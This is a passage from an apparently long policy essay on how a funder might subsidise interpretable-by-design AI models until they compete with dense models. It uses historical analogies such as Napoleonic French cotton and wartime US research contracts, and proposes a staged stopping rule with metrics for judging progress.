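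where S is the number of mechanised spindles per thousand inhabitants. The data cover 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. The department effect allows for lasting differences between places, and the year effect for changes that reached all of them. She estimated γ at 33.1, so doubling a department's distance from London added about 23 spindles per thousand people. Wool and leather, which had no new machines and less trade with Britain, showed no similar effect. Across the French Empire, capacity grew from 380,000 to about 1.4 million spindles.

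To see whether the effect lasted, Juhász isolated the part of each department's capacity in 1812 that came from its extra protection. Each additional spindle in 1812 led to two or three more in 1840, and five or six in 1887. The whole French industry grew about threefold by 1840 and fivefold by 1887, so the favoured departments roughly kept their share. These long-run figures are less certain than the short-run ones because differences in protection predicted capacity only weakly here. The published version, Juhász (2018), also finds higher industrial output per person in these departments into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

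The French cotton industry as a whole still could not match Britain's after the blockade. Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* that France banned British textiles until 1860 and then charged tariffs of 20% to 30%. In the middle of the century, French cotton goods were still about 25% more expensive than British ones, although French wages were more than a third lower. In her 2015 draft, Juhász noted that French cotton exports grew quickly after the war, which suggests that some firms had become competitive. Replying to Pseudoerasmus, she conceded that France could not compete with Britain in cloth, but doubted that it would have moved into factory production so early without the blockade. The blockade changed where in France people spun cotton by giving the north an advantage over the south. That advantage ended with the blockade, but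 the import ban continued to protect the industry from Britain.

An AI subsidy could likewise settle which laboratory or design leads interpretable research without making any of them competitive with dense models. Juhász also warns that protection is a blunt tool where the underlying conditions for an industry are missing. Much of France already had what mechanised spinning needed, whereas weight-sparse transformers still lack suitable chips and efficient training software. She told the American Economic Association (2018) that the argument for protection applies only to countries behind the technological frontier. Interpretable models are also behind, and their developers can copy a good deal from dense models, but they will have less to copy as they catch up.

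American research contracts in the Second World War come closest to a temporary subsidy that permanently changed the direction of research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development signed over 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth about $7.4 billion at recent prices according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), which used data on all the inventions the office funded, found that the contracts started clusters of technology firms across the country, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently toward the technologies the office had supported.

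They attribute the persistence to self-reinforcing growth and to the advantages of working near others in the same field. That is encouraging for a funder who concentrates money in a few places. But the government kept paying for a great deal of research during the Cold War, and the wartime contracts covered many technologies, some of which had no established rival to overtake.

### How far the comparison goes

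| Case | Size and length of support | Gap at the start | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Several research teams, four years | Described without a figure | Assistants in wide use are still dense models |
| Fifth Generation | $417 million, 11 years | No figure | Little demand; trained engineers and a successor programme |
| Neural networks | A standing CIFAR programme since 2004 | No figure | Support continues; neural networks dominate |
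| Light-water reactors | The Navy's submarine programme, from the late 1940s | Probably small; heavy water at first cost less to run | Light water dominates civilian power |
| French cotton | A disruption of trade, about ten years | At least twofold in the price of yarn | The north kept its lead; an import ban lasted until 1860 |
| US wartime research | $7.4 billion, during the war | Many technologies, no single gap | Effects until at least the 1970s |

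Only the cotton case has a number for the starting gap, so the table can't show how large a gap a given amount of money will close. It also can't give a success rate, because historians and economists have more reason to study a technology that came to dominate than a small programme that changed nothing. People remember the Fifth Generation project partly because it was so large.

None of the six cleanly tests tipping between rival designs. To learn more from its own programme, a funder would have to measure the gap before the first grant and decide in advance which changes would count as success.

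### Signs that researchers would stay

The most useful signs are changes that grants alone could not produce. One is that teams start to train interpretable models at their own expense, and the funder should count these teams. In French spinning, new firms accounted for most of the growth that protection caused in the first years of the trade disruption. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of individual weights is valuable, but they used models that others had trained, so it doesn't show that anyone would pay to train another.

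Guide Labs meets the standard better, because private investors have backed it. But investors often support a company for years before it has many customers. Teams at several organisations still training new models two years after they started would be stronger evidence than one start-up.

Adoption by a frontier developer, one that builds the most capable models, would be stronger evidence if the design appeared in a product, because the developer would then accept any extra cost each time a customer used it. OpenAI's release of weight-sparse models for research does not count. The funder should also wait for the product's next version, since a company might try a design once for publicity but would be unlikely to build a second model on one that lost money. Both versions should keep the readable part, because a developer could borrow a useful training method and leave out the concept module.

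The cost ratio at a fixed standard of readability should also fall in equal-compute tests run by people with no stake in the result. The dense model in these tests must use current methods, because researchers deciding what to do next compare their options with the best dense models available now, and a design can improve every year against a 2024 model while falling further behind current ones. An old dense model is still the right comparison for measuring whether interpretable research is getting harder.

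Five tests, one at the start and one after each of four years, would cost about $4.4 million in computing if each test took two runs like Steerling-8B's, at about $442,000 a run. That is 5% of the $87 million programme.

Finally, if the research is self-sustaining, researchers should stay in the field when their grants end. The funder can test this before closing the whole programme by giving a random half of the teams an extra year of money and comparing how many researchers stay in each half. This test would reveal little in a small programme. Suppose eight of ten researchers with the extra year stayed, and five of ten without it. If the money made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six. With 50 researchers in each half and the same proportions, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

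Researchers staying in the field doesn't show that the research is self-sustaining if another charity has taken over their salaries. The funder should ask who pays them now, and whether that organisation wants the models or supports the research for its own sake.

### Signs that can mislead

A subsidy encourages researchers to relabel work they were already doing. A team that builds mixture-of-experts models could present its next model as modular and therefore interpretable. Comparing grant proposals with earlier papers, as Myers did, might not catch this, because it compares wording, which applicants can easily change. The training code is harder to disguise. If the architecture, training objective and experiments are the same as before the grant, only the description has changed.

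Paper counts can rise for a while after the money stops, because researchers publish work they did earlier. In Myers's study of NIH grants, the extra papers did not last. The funder should date each paper by when its experiments took place and keep counting for at least two years after the grants end.

Readability scores can improve even when the explanations don't. A developer could raise the share of a model's output that passes through concepts to 100% by removing whatever bypasses them, and a stronger AI system can find more rules in an unchanged model. A better test is whether an explanation helps people predict behaviour they have not seen, as the bracket-counting circuit did when it led researchers to a new failure. Testers could give one group the explanation and another group only examples of the model's output. If both groups predict new failures equally well, the higher score has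 no practical value.

The funder needs to count papers, researchers and computing for models that are interpretable by design separately from those for post-hoc tools, because people call both kinds of work "interpretability". DARPA's programme, for example, would be hard to judge from a count of papers on explainable AI, because it paid for explanation interfaces and psychology as well as models. If the total for interpretability grows while the counts for interpretable-by-design models stay flat, the field is not tipping toward interpretable architectures.

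### A staged stopping rule

The worked example can be the basis for a rule. It starts at k = 2 with ε = 3, and k falls by a factor of 1.2 each year. The schedule below sets a target for each annual review and pays 25% more than the minimum multiple at that target. All the figures are illustrative and depend on these assumptions.

| Review | Target cost ratio (k) | Multiple paid over the next year (1 + q) | Funder's share |
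|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 5.0 | 80% |
| After 1 year | 1.67 | 3.5 | 71% |
| After 2 years | 1.39 | 2.4 | 59% |
| After 3 years | 1.16 | 1.7 | 40% |
| After 4 years | 1.00 | Subsidy ends | 0% |

If k meets the target, the funder moves to the next row. If k has clearly fallen but missed the target, the funder keeps the current rate for another year. If k has not clearly fallen after two years, the funder ends the large subsidy and gives the teams a year's notice.

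The two-year wait allows for measurement error. With the exponent for ordinary autoregressive models, a year's planned progress narrows the difference in loss by only about 1.1%. An error of half a percent in that difference changes k by about 9%, so if we compared two successive tests, we could easily miss a year of real progress or see progress that hadn't happened. Over two years, k should fall by about 31%, which is much easier to detect. The 25% margin also allows for measurement error, since a 9% error in k changes the required multiple by about 18% at ε = 3.

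Suppose the first test gives a k of 2.0 and the next two give 1.65 and 1.5. The ratio has met the first target and missed the second, but it is still falling, so the funder pays the 3.5 multiple for another year. If the tests instead give 2.0, 1.95 and 2.05, the differences are within the error, so the large subsidy ends. If the $87 million had been spent at an even rate, about half would be left for the notice period and other work.

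Slow progress could keep the subsidy going for a long time. If k fell by a factor of only 1.1 a year, a twofold gap would take a little over seven years to close. An eight-year limit would allow for this and still give the programme an end date.

The funder may have to cover all the costs for the first two years, but from the third year it should expect companies or customers to pay part of them. If k meets its targets but nobody else will contribute, buyers probably do not value the models enough, and more research money will not solve that. The funder could then put the remaining money into purchase commitments, and close the programme if these attract no interest.

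The schedule could also discourage good work, because a team that lowers k would cause its own grant to be cut sooner. The rate should depend on the best result in the field, and teams that lower k should get a bonus or a longer contract. The funder should publish the rule before awarding the first grant. Researchers are more likely to leave a secure career in dense models if they know one bad test cannot end their funding.

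Two successive tests at parity or better (k at 1 or below), together with teams or products that do not depend on the funder's money, would justify ending the subsidy. The funder could then keep testing for two more years and hold some money in reserve in case a temporary advance in dense models reopened the gap.

Weight-sparse transformers need a different schedule, because at k = 100 the subsidy rate is so high that adjusting it makes little difference. A funder could support a team of five at about $5 million a year and ask for a tenfold reduction in k at fixed readability within four years. The team would have to cut k by a factor of nearly 1.8 each year, and at that pace going from 100 to 2 would take just under seven years. If the team made no measurable progress in four years, the funder would have spent $20 million, which is much less than a GPT-3-level sparse model might cost.

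### Stopping too early and paying for too long

If the funder in the worked example stopped after three years, k would be about 1.16 and interpretable research would earn only about 75% as much as opaque research, so researchers would have a good reason to go back to opaque research. How much progress was then lost would depend on how much interpretable designs gain from dense models. Suppose all interpretable research stopped. Within a year, k would return to about 1.8 if half of opaque progress still carried over, but would reach only about 1.3 if 90% did.

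Stopping early is therefore particularly risky for designs that differ most from dense models. The funder could reduce the damage by paying someone to maintain the training code and update the trained models after the main programme ends. A later funder could then start from working software instead of rebuilding it from old papers.

Paying for too long is also a danger, because recipients have a reason to defend their subsidy. A ban on British textiles protected French cotton producers for more than four decades after the Napoleonic Wars. Pseudoerasmus gives a longer example from New England, where textile makers still had higher manufacturing costs than their Lancashire rivals in 1904, despite effective protection of 238%. Protection evidently did not fix this backwardness, though it may not have caused all of it. An independent test and a published end date would make it harder for grant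 recipients to argue every year that they need a little longer.

Neural networks are an awkward case for any strict stopping rule. CIFAR had supported them for about eight years when they began to win important comparisons. No one was measuring a cost ratio, but a funder who had demanded steady progress might have given up in 2008, just before cheaper hardware and more data improved their prospects. The Fifth Generation project ran for a similar time and never found its market. Midway through either programme, a funder would have struggled to tell whether it would succeed.

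A sensible compromise is to end the large subsidy when k stops falling but keep a small group at work. A team of five costing $5 million a year would need $50 million over ten years, or 1% of the $5 billion illustration. The funder should then treat the group's work as long-term basic research and stop counting on it to tip the field. It might also pay indefinitely for interpretable models in a few dangerous uses, if their safety value there justified the expense.

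### Backing several designs without spreading the money too thin

A successful subsidy could also establish the wrong interpretable design. A concept module is the favourite because it may cost little more than a dense model, but it leaves most of the computation opaque. If it became standard, auditors would learn to check concepts, companies would build software around them, and a regulator might write them into its rules. A design that explained far more of the model would then have to displace concept modules as well as dense models.

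Light-water reactors show how hard it can be to return to an alternative. In the 1980s, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was still reviewing other reactor designs that might be safer and more reliable, but by then no American utility would seriously consider ordering a nuclear plant. It is better to compare designs before customers and suppliers commit to one.

Supporting several designs protects against a bad choice. If each of five designs had an independent one-in-five chance of working, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one would work. The real figure is probably lower because the designs share some obstacles, such as chips made for dense arithmetic.

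But dividing the money also slows every design. In the $3 billion-a-year illustration, 90% of opaque progress carries over and a twofold gap closes in 3.8 years. If the funder split that money between two unrelated designs, each would get half the research effort. Under Bloom and colleagues' assumption about crowded fields, halving the effort leaves about 60% of the output, so each gap would take nearly ten years to close. With five designs, every gap with the opaque line would grow.

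The funder can avoid much of this conflict by comparing designs while experiments are cheap. Five teams at $5 million a year each would cost $50 million over two years, less than 1% of the illustration's $11 billion research total. Independent testers would measure each design's cost and how well its explanations help people predict failures. The funder would then concentrate on the best design, or the best two if they were close, and keep a small team on the most readable of the others, even if that design was expensive.

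The funder should wait until after this comparison to pay for large training runs. Small models can be a misleading guide to how a design will perform at scale, so the funder could train the two best candidates at an intermediate size before making its final choice. It should also base any purchasing standard on what people can predict about a model, without naming an architecture, so that a better interpretable design can still win the contract later.
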